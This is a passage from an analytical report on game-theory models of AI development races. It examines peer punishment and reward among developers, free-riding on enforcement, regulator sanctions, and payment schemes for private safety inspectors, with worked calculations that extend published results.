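| 1, 1 | Reward | 100% | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.3, 1 | Punishment | 6% | 2% | under 1% | 0% |
| 0.3, 1 | Reward | 100% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 1.5, 3 | Punishment | 100% | 99% | 31% | 0% |
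| 1.5, 3 | Reward | 100% | over 99% | 20% | 0% |

In the compliance zone, reward and punishment are equally good because developers work safely without either. The only difference is that punishers survive alongside AS developers, while rewarders die out.

In the dilemma zone, punishment usually does at least as well as reward. Han and colleagues find one exception, when the incentive slows its user a lot but has a much larger effect on the other developer. The last two rows show their example. They report that reward leaves less unsafe work than punishment in this case, and that the difference is clearer at β = 0.1. The calculation gives the same result, with punishment of this strength leaving the population unsafe most of the time at β = 0.1 and reward almost never doing so.

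Their explanation for the exception is less convincing. They argue that larger costs and effects make AS developers replace rewarders more quickly, which can outweigh the movement from AS to AU. But this replacement is already so quick that speeding it up hardly matters. Two rewarders' earnings depend only on the difference between the effect and the cost, so a reward with a cost of 0.3 and an effect of 1.8 also leaves 20 per cent unsafe work. The higher cost does change punishment, because a punisher that loses 0.3 in speed can win the race, while one that loses 1 or more can't finish it. Reward does better in the example mainly because punishers lose so much speed.

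In the column for a risk of 0.6, the population is unsafe over 99 per cent of the time even with a strong reward, although rewarders are comfortably risk-dominant over AU, with a threshold of 0.44. After rewarders have taken over, the population has to pass through AS, and at this risk a single AU newcomer has about an 11 per cent chance of taking over an AS population. A single rewarder has only about a 0.03 per cent chance of taking over an AU population. With this reward, the unsafe share falls below half only when the risk exceeds about 0.73, compared with 0.78 without any reward, so the practical benefit is much smaller than the fall in the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44 suggests.

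In the innovation zone, efficient punishment cuts unsafe work to 6 per cent in the table, but rewards leave it unchanged. A lone rewarder earns almost nothing among successful AU developers. If rewarders took over, AS developers would replace them, and AU developers would soon return. Han and colleagues count the fact that rewards don't reduce unsafe work here as an advantage, because they consider unsafe work the better outcome at low risk.

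That judgement is based on comparing AU developers with AS developers, but an effective reward makes a third outcome possible, in which safe developers reward each other. In the example, two rewarders earn 126 each per round, while two AU developers earn at most 77, even if disasters never happen. So at any level of risk, the developers would be better off if they all worked safely and rewarded each other. Rewards do no harm here, but imitation does not lead the population to the outcome in which everyone earns more.

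When Han and colleagues allow both incentives, the results look much like those for punishment alone. A punisher always works safely, so rewarders help it, but it doesn't help them back and displaces them just as an AS developer does. Han and colleagues conclude that peer punishment is more likely than peer reward to prevail if enforcement is left to developers.

Han, Santos and colleagues base their policy advice on how much is known about the risk. If the risk is uncertain, they consider rewards the safer choice, because rewards don't suppress useful development. If it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products, they think strong sanctions may work better. The advice to use rewards under uncertainty is sound only if suppressing low-risk development is the main worry, because a reward will do almost nothing if the risk turns out to be 0.6. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial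 Intelligence development*, a short summary of their work, they say that rewards and punishments are much harder to supply correctly here than in ordinary cooperation games, and the table helps explain why.

### Where the extra speed would come from

When s_β is greater than s_α, a reward increases the two developers' combined speed. In the main example, two safe developers who reward each other move at 2.5, while an AU developer moves at 1.5, so cooperation speeds up development more than neglecting safety does. In the model, the rewarders can still take every precaution at this higher speed, at the same cost per round and with no added risk of disaster.

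Shared knowledge is the most plausible source of such a gain. A company that has already built a testing tool can give another company a copy in little more than the time it takes to explain it, which saves the recipient from building its own. Lending an engineer produces a net gain only if the borrower needs that engineer's skills more than the lender does, because the lender has to do without them. Even shared knowledge may not give the steady boost that the model assumes, because a company can hand over a particular discovery only once.

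Unsafe developers could share knowledge too. Suppose that two AU developers gave each other the same help as two rewarders do, while neither type helped the other. The threshold would become

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s + s_β − s_α),

which is 0.58 in the example instead of 0.44. Rewards are most useful if safe developers can keep the benefits of cooperation to themselves.

Experiments with people also suggest that a reward has to be worth more to the recipient than it costs the sender. Vyrastekova and van Soest (2008), in *On the (in)effectiveness of rewards in sustaining cooperation*, put 80 students into groups of five that shared a resource. In each round, each participant chose how many of 13 tokens to use to extract from the resource. Using 6 each was best for the group, but purely self-interested players would use 10. After 15 rounds, they played another 15 in which they could also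 send each other rewards.

In half of the groups, the giver of a reward gave up one point and the receiver got one point, and extraction didn't change significantly. In the other half, the receiver got three points, and extraction fell significantly. Participants in these groups earned 121 per cent of what self-interested players would have earned from the resource, compared with 86 per cent in the groups with one-point rewards. The researchers suggest that help is often worth more to the receiver than to the giver outside the laboratory too, for example when people help a neighbour whose time is worth more at that moment than their own.

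This result supports the general condition but not the model's thresholds. The students could cooperate more to attract rewards, whereas an AU developer never changes its behaviour during a race. In a follow-up experiment, *Rewards and cooperation in social dilemma games* (Stoop, van Soest and Vyrastekova, 2018) found that rewards sustained cooperation in a standard game in which players contribute to a common pot, but worked much less well when players could also take from it. AI developers can also take from each other, for instance by hiring away staff.

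OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a well-known promise that closely resembles a peer reward. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the model, OpenAI would be a rewarder that gives up its own race entirely to help a safe rival. Pooling the two companies' researchers and computers might well add more speed than it took away, but the helper would get none of the prize unless the other company agreed to share it.

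Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. This is unsurprising given the model's payoffs, since a developer loses so much by helping a rival that doesn't help in return, but one company's change of wording is weak evidence for the model.

If helping slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, peer rewards have essentially no effect. When both changes in speed are 1 and the risk is 0.75, the share of unsafe work falls from 96 to 92 per cent, but only because the model now picks newcomers from three strategies, two of them safe. Adding a duplicate of AS instead would produce the same fall.

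Even a large gain in speed matters only because the model measures earnings per round, and the same is true of the delay that punishment causes. If developers counted total earnings from a single race instead, the rewarders in the example would earn about 5,040 each and the AS developers 5,100, because faster races leave less time to earn market income. The threshold for risk dominance would then stay at about two-thirds, with or without rewards.

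## Why developers leave enforcement to others

A developer who punishes or rewards others gives up speed, while every safe developer benefits if unsafe work becomes less common as a result. Developers are therefore tempted to work safely and leave enforcement to others, which researchers call second-order free-riding. In *Why people punish defectors* (2001), Henrich and Boyd describe second-order free-riders as people who cooperate in the main activity but don't punish those who fail to cooperate. They earn more than punishers because they give up nothing to punish others, so people tend to copy them. In the race game, the second-order free-rider is the always-safe (AS) developer.

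### How free-riders replace enforcers

AS developers quickly displace peer rewarders (RS) because AS developers accept rewards without giving any. They replace peer punishers (PS) more slowly, by chance, because the two types earn the same while everyone works safely. If half of all newcomers are AS and half are always-unsafe (AU), AS developers take over a population of 100 punishers after about 200 newcomers on average.

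This drift is dangerous because AU developers can invade a population of AS developers far more easily than a population of punishers. At a disaster risk of 0.75, with β = 0.01 and a speed cost and effect of 1, a single AU developer's chance of taking over is about one in 500 against AS developers and one in five million against punishers. Nearly every return to unsafe work therefore begins after free-riding AS developers have replaced the punishers.

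A population can include some free-riders and still keep unsafe development unprofitable. At a risk of 0.6, a lone AU developer among AS developers earns 61 per round, while the AS developers earn about 50. Replacing an AS developer with a punisher lowers the AU developer's earnings by about 0.4, so 27 punishers are enough to make unsafe work less profitable than safe work. But until an unsafe developer appears, safe developers earn the same with 27 punishers as with none, so imitation does not maintain the number of punishers.

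Drift might be slower if some developers copied the majority instead of whoever earns more. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, simulated players on a grid who could cooperate, defect or punish. Cooperation was highest when about 40 per cent copied the majority of their neighbours and the rest learned from their own earnings, and lowest when 80 per cent copied the majority. Copying the majority could also keep an unsafe industry unsafe, so it is unclear whether it would make the race safer.

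### When punishing is a sacrifice and when it pays

Against an AU developer, an AS developer earns 0.6 per round. A punisher earns about −1 if punishment slows both sides by 1, and about 71.5 if it slows the punisher by only 0.3. The next table shows how these payoffs affect a population of 40 AS, 40 PS and 20 AU developers at a risk of 0.75.

| Speed cost, speed effect | AS earns | PS earns | AU earns |
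|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 24.6 |
| 0.3, 1 | 40.8 | 55.1 | 19.8 |

In the top row, free-riders earn slightly more than punishers. In the bottom row, they earn much less because they miss the prizes that punishers win from unsafe rivals. In that case, no one has a reason to leave enforcement to others while unsafe developers are around.

The stationary distributions in the papers leave out both differences, because AS and PS developers compete there only when there is nobody to punish. AS developers can therefore still replace PS developers by chance, even when punishing benefits the punisher. At a risk of 0.75, the payoff formulas imply that the population spends about 45 per cent of its time in AS and less than 1 per cent in AU. It spends so little time in AU because a lone punisher has about a 40 per cent chance of taking over an unsafe population. That chance is below 0.1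 per cent when punishment slows both the punisher and its target by 1.

Occasional mistakes could help punishers do better than AS developers in the race. In ordinary cooperation games, mistakes undermine punishers, who then keep giving up some of their own payoff to punish, as Panchanathan and Boyd point out in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*. Suppose an AS developer cuts a corner once by mistake and gains half a step on a punisher. If punishment slows both by 1 in the next round, the AS developer keeps its lead and wins. If it slows the AS developer by 1 but the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher moves 0.2 steps ahead and wins instead.

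When punishment is this profitable, developers also use it too much. It is just as profitable in the innovation zone, where rivals' work is low-risk, so a developer that gains from slowing them has no reason to stop there.

In a narrow range, punishing slightly raises a developer's income without overshooting. If s_β is greater than s × s_α, a punisher that still loses the race gets a larger share of the market income than an AS developer would. With *s* = 1.5, a speed cost of 0.8 and a speed effect of 1.25, a punisher earns nearly 0.8 per round against an AU developer, compared with 0.6 for an AS developer. Punishers are then risk-dominant over AU only above a risk of about 0.5, so unsafe work still prevails in the innovation zone. But the gain is small and disappears once everyone is safe, so it wouldn't prevent drift.

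### Punishers and rewarders in the same population

When AS, AU, PS and RS developers are all available, rewarders lose to both AS developers and punishers, who take rewards without giving any. Han and colleagues find about as much unsafe work as when punishers are available without rewarders. The payoff formulas support this in most cases, but not when the reward is strong. The table gives long-run shares of unsafe work at a risk of 0.75 with β = 0.01.

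| Speed cost, speed effect | AS, AU and PS | AS, AU and RS | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 49% | 92% | 47% |
| 0.3, 1 | under 1% | 46% | under 1% |
| 1.5, 3 | 31% | 20% | 9% |

In the last row, combining the two incentives leaves less unsafe work than using either alone. A rewarder is more likely than a punisher to take over an unsafe population, and rewarders start about four in five of the shifts away from unsafe work. Punishers or AS developers then replace the rewarders almost at once, and AU developers can rarely invade the punishers. Han and colleagues are right that punishers are more likely to survive, since rewarders are present less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but rewards still help to reduce unsafe work.

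### Free-riding on a safety pledge

Free-riding can also occur when developers pledge to work safely. Han and colleagues' paper on pledges includes a developer that makes the pledge and keeps it if its rival pledges too, but never punishes a rival that breaks it. They call this developer a second-order free-rider. It earns the same as a pledging punisher until one of them meets a developer that breaks its pledge, so the two can replace each other by chance, as AS and PS developers do.

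In Han and colleagues' results, punishers nevertheless dominate the lower part of the dilemma zone. When punishment is inefficient, some developers who pledge and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues conclude that participants need an effective way to punish cheats, and suggest damaging the cheats' public reputation. They also consider having an outside institution punish cheats, so that developers can't free-ride on each other's punishing, but they don't model who pays for it.

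### Letting developers leave the race

Research on ordinary cooperation games offers several remedies for second-order free-riding, including making participation optional. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) modelled 100 players, five of whom at a time could join a shared project. Contributors each put 1 unit into a pot, which was tripled and divided equally among everyone who joined. Punishers also contributed, and gave up another 0.3 units to fine each non-contributor in the group 1 unit. Players who stayed out received 1 unit, which is more than players get if nobody contributes but less than the 2 units they get if everyone does.

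In the long run, the population consisted of punishers 72 per cent of the time and non-contributors 5 per cent. When everyone had to take part, non-contributors prevailed 100 per cent of the time.

The option to stay out breaks up a population of non-contributors. They get nothing from each other, so staying out gives a higher payoff and becomes common. Groups then become small, and in a group of two a contributor gets back 1.5 units for each unit it puts in, so contributing is worthwhile again and punishers have a chance to spread. Optional participation therefore allows punishment to return after a collapse, but it doesn't stop second-order free-riding, because contributors who don't punish can still replace punishers by chance. When Hauert and colleagues let punishers also fine those who stayed out, the punishers' share fell to 40 per cent.

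This remedy assumes a safe income that doesn't depend on what others do. It also assumes that someone left without partners gets only that income, but in the AI race, a developer left without a rival would win the whole prize. At a risk of 0.6, an AU developer earns about 31 per round against another AU developer, but 62 if its rival withdraws.

Withdrawal from the race could still help, because a safe developer without a rival would earn 103. In a simple extension of the race, safe work becomes more profitable than unsafe work once about 42 per cent of developers have left. That many would leave only if they could earn at least 44 per round elsewhere, and if they could earn more than 51, safe developers would leave too. At a risk of 0.75, the minimum falls from 44 to about 24, which is still six times the whole market's income in a round. Withdrawal therefore works only if developers have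 an alternative worth a large part of the prize.

No published race model appears to include such an exit. In Han and colleagues' model, developers who refuse the pledge stay in the race and work unsafely.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

Another remedy is to have everyone pay for punishment before anyone misbehaves. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva et al., 2010) compares such a punishment pool with punishment by individuals, and likens the pool to paying towards a police force. Even when everyone contributes to the main project, it is clear who is free-riding on punishment, because they haven't paid into the pool.

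The pool succeeded only when it fined these free-riders too, in which case pool-punishers took over the whole population. Without those fines, pool-punishers made up only one-seventh of the population when there were no individual punishers, and individual punishers prevailed when both kinds were available. In Sigmund and colleagues' simulations, paying 0.7 into the pool reduces each contributor's income from 2 to 1.3 even when there is nobody to punish. Participation also had to be optional, as in the earlier model; otherwise non-contributors won.

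An enforcement fund that doesn't fine non-payers could make free-riding worse in the race. Suppose safe developers could pay 1 unit per round into such a fund, only about 2 per cent of the 51 they earn. Non-payers would then earn more than payers even when everyone worked safely. With β = 0.01, non-payers would replace payers 2.7 times as readily as payers replaced them. With β = 0.1, the ratio would be about 20,000. A fine larger than the payment would reverse this, provided the fund could collect it from developers who never agreed to join.

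No race model appears to include a pool that developers fund themselves. The outside institution in the paper on pledges comes closest, but it charges developers nothing. An enforcer might also take the money and do little. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) covers this possibility, but its model isn't a race.

### Refusing to help

Panchanathan and Boyd proposed in 2004 that people could punish free-riders by withholding help, which saves the punisher the cost of helping. In their model, group members first decide whether to contribute to a common project at a cost *C*. In each of the repeated rounds that follow, one member needs help, which costs each helper *c* and gives the recipient *b*. "Shunners" contribute to the project and refuse to help anyone who didn't.

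In a large group without mistakes, a free-rider can't invade a population of shunners if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > C,

where *w* is the probability that another opportunity to help follows. The left side is the value of belonging to the group over all the occasions for help. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *w* = 0.95 and *C* = 5, this value is 20, well above the cost of contributing. Contributors who help everyone do worse than shunners because they waste help on people in bad standing, including those who failed to help someone by mistake. Shunners therefore have no second-order free-rider problem with them.

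In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, Fowler (2005) objected that the model leaves out people who accept help but never give it, and showed that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version if they enter. But in the original model, anyone who fails to help a person in good standing loses their own good standing until they help again. People who never help would therefore lose help too, which should limit the damage if shunners can observe who helps whom.

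The more serious difficulty is that shunning can't get started in a population whose members already help each other regardless of who contributed to the project. Shunners refuse to help non-contributors and soon receive no help themselves. An AI company that stopped sharing research with unsafe rivals could face the same problem if the rest of the industry kept sharing. The condition above also doesn't depend on how much good the project does, so shunning can sustain a harmful rule as easily as a useful one.

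Rewarders do not help AU developers, which is already part of this remedy, but they do help AS developers, who give nothing back. Suppose instead that rewarders helped only other rewarders. With a speed cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3, an AS developer would earn 51 against a rewarder instead of 401, while two rewarders would still earn 126 each. Free-riders could then no longer displace rewarders. At a risk of 0.6, the long-run share of unsafe work would fall from over 99 per cent to almost zero, but it would be as hard as before for the first rewarders to take over an unsafe population.

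Selective help requires developers to know each other's records before the race begins. Panchanathan and Boyd likewise assume that everyone in a group knows how the others have behaved. One round of misplaced help would put an AS developer 4.5 steps ahead of the rewarder, enough to win the whole prize. No published race model appears to have tested selective help. Han and colleagues left reputation to future work in 2021, and a 2026 review by Han and colleagues still lists the choice of institutional arrangements as an open question.

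## Sanctions by a regulator, and how to pay for inspection

A regulator outside the race can slow unsafe developers. No developer then has to slow itself down to punish another, so none can free-ride on others' punishing. But the regulator has to find out who is working unsafely, and if it relies on private inspectors, it has to pay them in a way that makes careful inspection worthwhile.

### Slowing unsafe developers from outside

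In their paper on safety pledges, Han and colleagues also simulate a sanctioning institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations. Without pledges, the population contains only always-safe (AS) and always-unsafe (AU) developers. The institution lowers an AU developer's speed from *s* to *s* − s_β, and no developer loses speed by punishing another.

With strong selection (β = 1), speed effects of 1 and 0.5 both reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but also in part of the innovation zone, where developers as a group earn more from unsafe work than from safe work. The smaller effect reduced unsafe work less in both zones.

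The risk-dominance test shows why. If the slowed AU developer is still at least as fast as a safe one, it wins as before, only later. One can then put its new speed into the old threshold, which gives

**p_r > 1 − 1/(3(s − s_β)).**

If s_β is larger than *s* − 1, the AU developer moves at less than speed 1 and the safe developer wins. A safe developer then gets half the prize against a safe rival and all of it against an AU rival. An AU developer gets nothing against a safe rival and less than half the prize against another AU developer. Against an even mix of rivals, safe developers do better on average, so imitation selects safe work at every level of risk, even zero.

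The table gives the disaster risk above which imitation selects safe work, counting only the prize.

| Unsafe speed *s* | Group earns more from safe work above | No sanction | s_β = 0.5 | s_β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | No minimum | No minimum |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | No minimum |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The same sanction can therefore be too strong for one technology and too weak for another. A speed effect of 1 eliminates unsafe work at every level of risk if neglecting safety makes developers 50 per cent faster, but barely changes the threshold if neglecting safety makes them three times as fast.

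In two entries, 0.67 for *s* = 1.5 and 0.67 for *s* = 2, the sanction leaves both developers at exactly speed 1. The AU developer still wins because it gained a lead in the first round, but the safe developer would win if the sanction were slightly larger.

An outside sanction also makes it much easier for safe work to spread in an unsafe industry. With *s* = 1.5 and a speed effect of 1, a lone safe developer beats every AU rival and earns about 102 per round. AU developers earn about 27(1 − p_r) against each other, because the regulator slows both. Peer punishers slow only the rivals they race, so they can't reduce what AU developers earn against each other.

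These results assume that the regulator notices every unsafe developer and can slow it immediately. Han and colleagues leave the institution's own costs to future work.

### Taking money instead of speed

A regulator could also let an unsafe developer win and then take part of what it earned. A fine on its total race earnings would matter much more than losing a single round's income in the 2019 version of the race.

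As an illustration from the model, suppose that a regulator takes a share *f* of an unsafe developer's race earnings with probability *q*. On average the developer keeps 1 − *qf* of what it would otherwise have earned. Imitation then selects safe work when

**(1 − p_r)(1 − qf) · 3s < 1.**

With *s* = 1.5, the fine has to exceed the following share of race earnings:

| Disaster risk | Certain detection | 60% chance of detection |
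|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 74% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.35 | 66% | Impossible |

At a risk of 0.6, for example, (1 − p_r) · 3*s* is 1.8, so sanctions work only if an unsafe developer expects to keep less than 1/1.8, or 56 per cent, of its earnings. If the regulator catches only 60 per cent of unsafe developers, even taking all the earnings of those it catches works only when the risk is above about 0.44.

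If the expected fine, *qf*, is two-thirds of race earnings, the condition becomes (1 − p_r)*s* < 1, which is exactly the condition for safe work to earn the group more. A slowdown usually can't make the two conditions match. The two-thirds figure holds for any speed advantage, so a regulator wouldn't need to know *s* or the disaster risk, but it would need to know how many developers compete in each race. With five instead of two, the expected fine would have to be about 91 per cent of race earnings. At *s* = 1.5, safe work earns the group more once the disaster risk is above 0.33. No slowdown puts the threshold there, because it jumps from 0.67 to no minimum at all as soon as the unsafe developer becomes the slower one.

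A fine, unlike a delay, also deters developers who care about total earnings from a single race rather than earnings per round. At a risk of 0.6, an expected fine of 17 per cent would be enough to deter them.

A fine reduces what an unsafe developer earns but doesn't change who wins the race. At a risk of 0.6 and with an expected fine of half its earnings, an AU developer among other AU developers still earns about 15 per round, while a lone safe developer among them earns 0.6. Safe work becomes more profitable only once about 42 per cent of developers are safe. If an industry already works unsafely, a fine could therefore take a very long time to change behaviour, unlike a slowdown that lets safe developers win.

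The European Union has powers of both kinds. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models by restricting a model's availability on the EU market or fining its provider up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover.

A fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover equals the 44 per cent of the race prize given above only if the company's turnover is about 15 times what it earned from the race, which might be true of a large conglomerate with a minor AI product. If a company's turnover is about the same as its race earnings, a 3 per cent fine that is certain to be imposed lowers the threshold only from 0.778 to 0.771.

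Restricting access to the market could be a stronger sanction than a fine, because a safe rival can then sell to the customers the unsafe developer loses. Suppose the restriction is certain and permanent, and a safe rival eventually collects the whole European part of the prize. At a risk of 0.6, imitation would then select safe work if Europe accounted for more than about 21 per cent of the prize. A fine would have to take more than twice that share to have the same effect. A temporary restriction would have a weaker effect, especially if the unsafe company could return before its rival finished.

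### Hiring private inspectors

All these sanctions depend on detecting unsafe development. Governments may lack the staff and equipment to examine the newest AI systems, so Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one to show that they met the targets. Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would push these regulators to develop better tests.

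*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) added such private regulators to the race. Its model has 50 AI companies and 50 inspectors, and members of each group imitate peers who earn more. Each inspector chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality inspector pays a cost of 1 for good tools and staff, and catches an unsafe developer with probability p_h, which is 0.6 in the main example. A low-quality inspector avoids this cost but catches nobody.

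Developers see which kind of inspector they face before they decide how to work. The model therefore includes, besides AS and AU developers, a responsive developer (VS), which works safely under a high-quality inspector and unsafely under a low-quality one.

An inspector that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The developer then has a one-in-three chance of still beating a safe rival, because progress in AI is uncertain, and no longer runs the risk of a disaster. The table gives developers' earnings per round at a disaster risk of 0.6, leaving out the small round income as Bova and colleagues do. (Their published payoff table seems to omit the speed advantage when an unsafe developer beats a safe one. The figures here include it.)

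| Inspector | Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| High quality | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| High quality | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by working unsafely under a low-quality inspector and safely under a high-quality one. At this level of risk, responsive developers therefore do best, and whether the industry is safe depends on what inspectors find profitable.

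Paying every inspector the same amount wouldn't make high quality more attractive, since low-quality inspectors would get the same money and avoid the cost of better inspection. Bova and colleagues assume that the government can't tell high- and low-quality inspectors apart in advance, so it can only base payment on what an inspector catches or misses. They compare two ways of doing this.

A bounty pays the inspector *g* for catching unsafe work and nothing otherwise. A vigilant incentive pays *g* to every inspector, but inspectors who miss a violation must return it. With *g* = 1.2, inspectors earn the following amounts.

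| Developers | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| AU | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| VS | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

For example, a high-quality inspector facing AU developers expects a bounty of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which doesn't cover the cost of 1. Under the vigilant incentive, the inspector keeps the payment with probability 0.36, apparently because it must catch both unsafe rivals, so it expects 0.36 × 1.2 ≈ 0.43 before subtracting the cost.

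### Why bounties fail

With a bounty of 1.2, inspectors lose money by choosing high quality, whatever developers do. Raising the bounty above 1.67 makes high-quality inspection profitable while developers are AU.

The inspectors' profit doesn't last, because developers who face high-quality inspectors soon learn to work safely. With nobody to catch, the inspectors earn no bounties but still pay for their tools, so they switch to low quality. Developers who have become AS by then go back to unsafe work because no effective inspector is watching, and those who have become VS do so immediately.

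Once the population consists of low-quality inspectors and responsive (VS) developers, it tends to stay there. If an inspector invests in better tools, its clients start working safely, so it catches no one and never collects the bounty. It therefore earns −1 instead of 0, however large the bounty is. The population can leave this state only if AU developers replace VS developers by chance, which is possible because both work unsafely under low-quality inspection.

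We can calculate how much this matters by assuming that inspectors always switch to whichever quality pays more, while developers imitate one another with β = 0.02, as in the paper. At a disaster risk of 0.6, developers then work unsafely about 95 per cent of the time with a bounty of 10, and almost always with a bounty of 1.2.

Bova and colleagues compare the inspectors' complacency with that of credit-rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis. They also warn that inspectors whose income depends on bounties might exaggerate or invent violations, particularly when most developers are safe and real violations are rare.

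The argument against bounties depends heavily on developers knowing how good their inspector is. If they couldn't tell, they couldn't work safely only under good inspectors. A bounty of 10 would then make high-quality inspection worthwhile as long as more than one developer in six worked unsafely, so some unsafe work would have to remain, but far less than 95 per cent. An AI company can probably judge an inspector's staff and tests quite well after working with it, though it might not know in advance which of its systems the inspector will examine.

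### Why vigilant pay works, and when inspectors relax

The vigilant incentive makes high-quality inspection profitable in just the case where bounties fail. A high-quality inspector with responsive clients keeps the whole payment and earns 0.2 after costs. If it stops investing, its clients start cutting corners, it misses the violations and it loses the payment. The general condition for preferring high quality here is

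g > (cost of high quality) / (1 − p_l²),

where p_l is the probability that a low-quality inspector catches an unsafe developer. With p_l = 0, the payment only has to exceed the cost of 1.

This works only because developers respond to inspection. AS developers are safe anyway, so an inspector facing them can drop high-quality inspection without missing any unsafe behaviour, and it then earns 1.2 instead of 0.2. In this model, inspectors keep their quality high only when there are developers who would cut corners if they could.

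Responsive (VS) and always-safe (AS) developers behave identically under high-quality inspection, so AS developers can replace VS developers by chance. Inspectors then relax, and unsafe developers can return. As with peer punishment, the deterrent weakens while no one is behaving unsafely.

If the developers who return are AU, recovery is slow. A high-quality inspector earns −0.57 from them and a low-quality one earns 0, so inspectors have no reason to improve until responsive developers happen to replace the AU ones. A larger payment shortens this wait. If the payment is above 1/0.36, or about 2.8, high-quality inspectors earn more than low-quality ones even when developers are AU.

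The next table applies the calculation used above for the bounty of 10 to each scheme at a disaster risk of 0.6.

| Scheme | Payment *g* | Time developers work safely |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 1.2 | About 0% |
| Bounty | 10 | 5% |
| Vigilant | 1.2 | 67% |
| Vigilant | 3 | 95% |

Bova and colleagues likewise find that many but not all inspectors choose high quality in the dilemma zone under the vigilant incentive. They advise against very large payments, because inspectors would then keep slowing unsafe developers when the risk is low.

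The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), calls the inspectors auditors, renames bounties "adversarial incentives" and tests several variations. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 changes nothing, but cutting the number of AI companies to 10 weakens the vigilant incentive, because chance matters more in a small population. In the calculation above, the time spent working safely falls from 67 to about 52 per cent. This is a serious limitation if only a few companies develop the most advanced systems.

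Bova et al. also find that paying 20 per cent of the money as a bounty destroys the auditing system, while 10 per cent does little harm. The payoffs suggest this is because only the vigilant part of the payment rewards high quality when developers are responsive. With a total payment of 1.2, a 20 per cent bounty leaves 0.96 for that part, just below the cost of 1, whereas a 10 per cent bounty leaves 1.08. With a total payment of 2, a 20 per cent bounty would leave 1.6, so it wouldn't necessarily destroy the system.

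Auditors could also bear part of the liability for a disaster. In the model, a large enough penalty eliminates low-quality auditing at all but the lowest risks. But if high-quality auditors also faced large fines for violations they couldn't reasonably have found, they might leave the market.

Bug bounties, which companies pay to outside researchers for reporting flaws in their software, don't have the same problem. A company offers them because it wants to find the flaws, and it isn't usually punished when someone reports one. Bova et al. expect the problem to arise if regulators start using the reports to penalise companies.

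### How good inspection has to be

High-quality inspection deters unsafe work only if it catches enough of it. Putting the model's payoffs into the risk-dominance test, with a slowdown to half the safe speed and only the prize terms, gives

p_r > 1 − (3 − p_h)(1 + p_h) / [3s(3 + p_h)(1 − p_h)].

Without detection, the threshold reduces to 1 − 1/(3*s*), as before. With *s* = 1.5, it falls from 0.78 to 0.66 if inspectors catch 30 per cent of unsafe developers and to 0.41 if they catch 60 per cent. Above a detection rate of about 77 per cent, imitation selects safe work at every level of risk, even where safe work lowers developers' average earnings.

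Bova and colleagues report that a detection rate of around 0.6 best matches developers' behaviour to what benefits the group. The formula gives √7 − 2, or about 0.65, whatever the speed advantage. But the best rate depends on the penalty. It is about 0.45 if inspectors exclude unsafe developers from the race, and about 0.83 if inspectors only slow them to the speed of safe developers. Bova and colleagues doubt that regulators could exclude a powerful company, and point out that Microsoft stayed in its markets after its antitrust case. They therefore prefer the intermediate penalty.

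Nobody knows what detection rate private inspectors would achieve on the newest AI systems. Bova and colleagues suggest estimating it from audits of existing systems. In the journal version, they add that successful deterrence would make the rate harder to measure, because few incidents would be left to detect. One could instead test auditors on smaller departures from safety standards, but an auditor that finds minor problems might still miss the dangerous ones.

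### Private inspectors or a government inspector

Bova and colleagues also compare their regulatory market with a government that inspects developers itself. They give the government the same detection rate of 0.6 and assume it always inspects at high quality. In their results, the government deters unsafe work throughout the dilemma zone because, unlike private inspectors, it never lowers the quality of its inspections.

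The private market does better at low risk. With a disaster risk of 0.2, developers still work unsafely even under high-quality inspection. A government inspector keeps catching and slowing them, which cuts their average earnings from 60 to about 44 per round. Private inspectors with a vigilant payment of 1.2 lose money on such developers, so the inspectors stop investing and leave the developers alone. Bova and colleagues consider this a valuable safeguard when the government doesn't know how risky a technology is, and conclude that private inspectors handle uncertainty much better than direct regulation does.

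But the safeguard is imperfect, because inspectors give up when they can't deter developers, whether or not the developers' work is harmless. With a detection rate of 0.6, this happens at roughly the levels of risk where unsafe work benefits the group more than safe work. If the rate is only 0.3, inspectors also give up at risks from 0.33 to 0.66, where better inspection is most needed. The comparison also assumes that a government can't decide to inspect less when it sees little danger.

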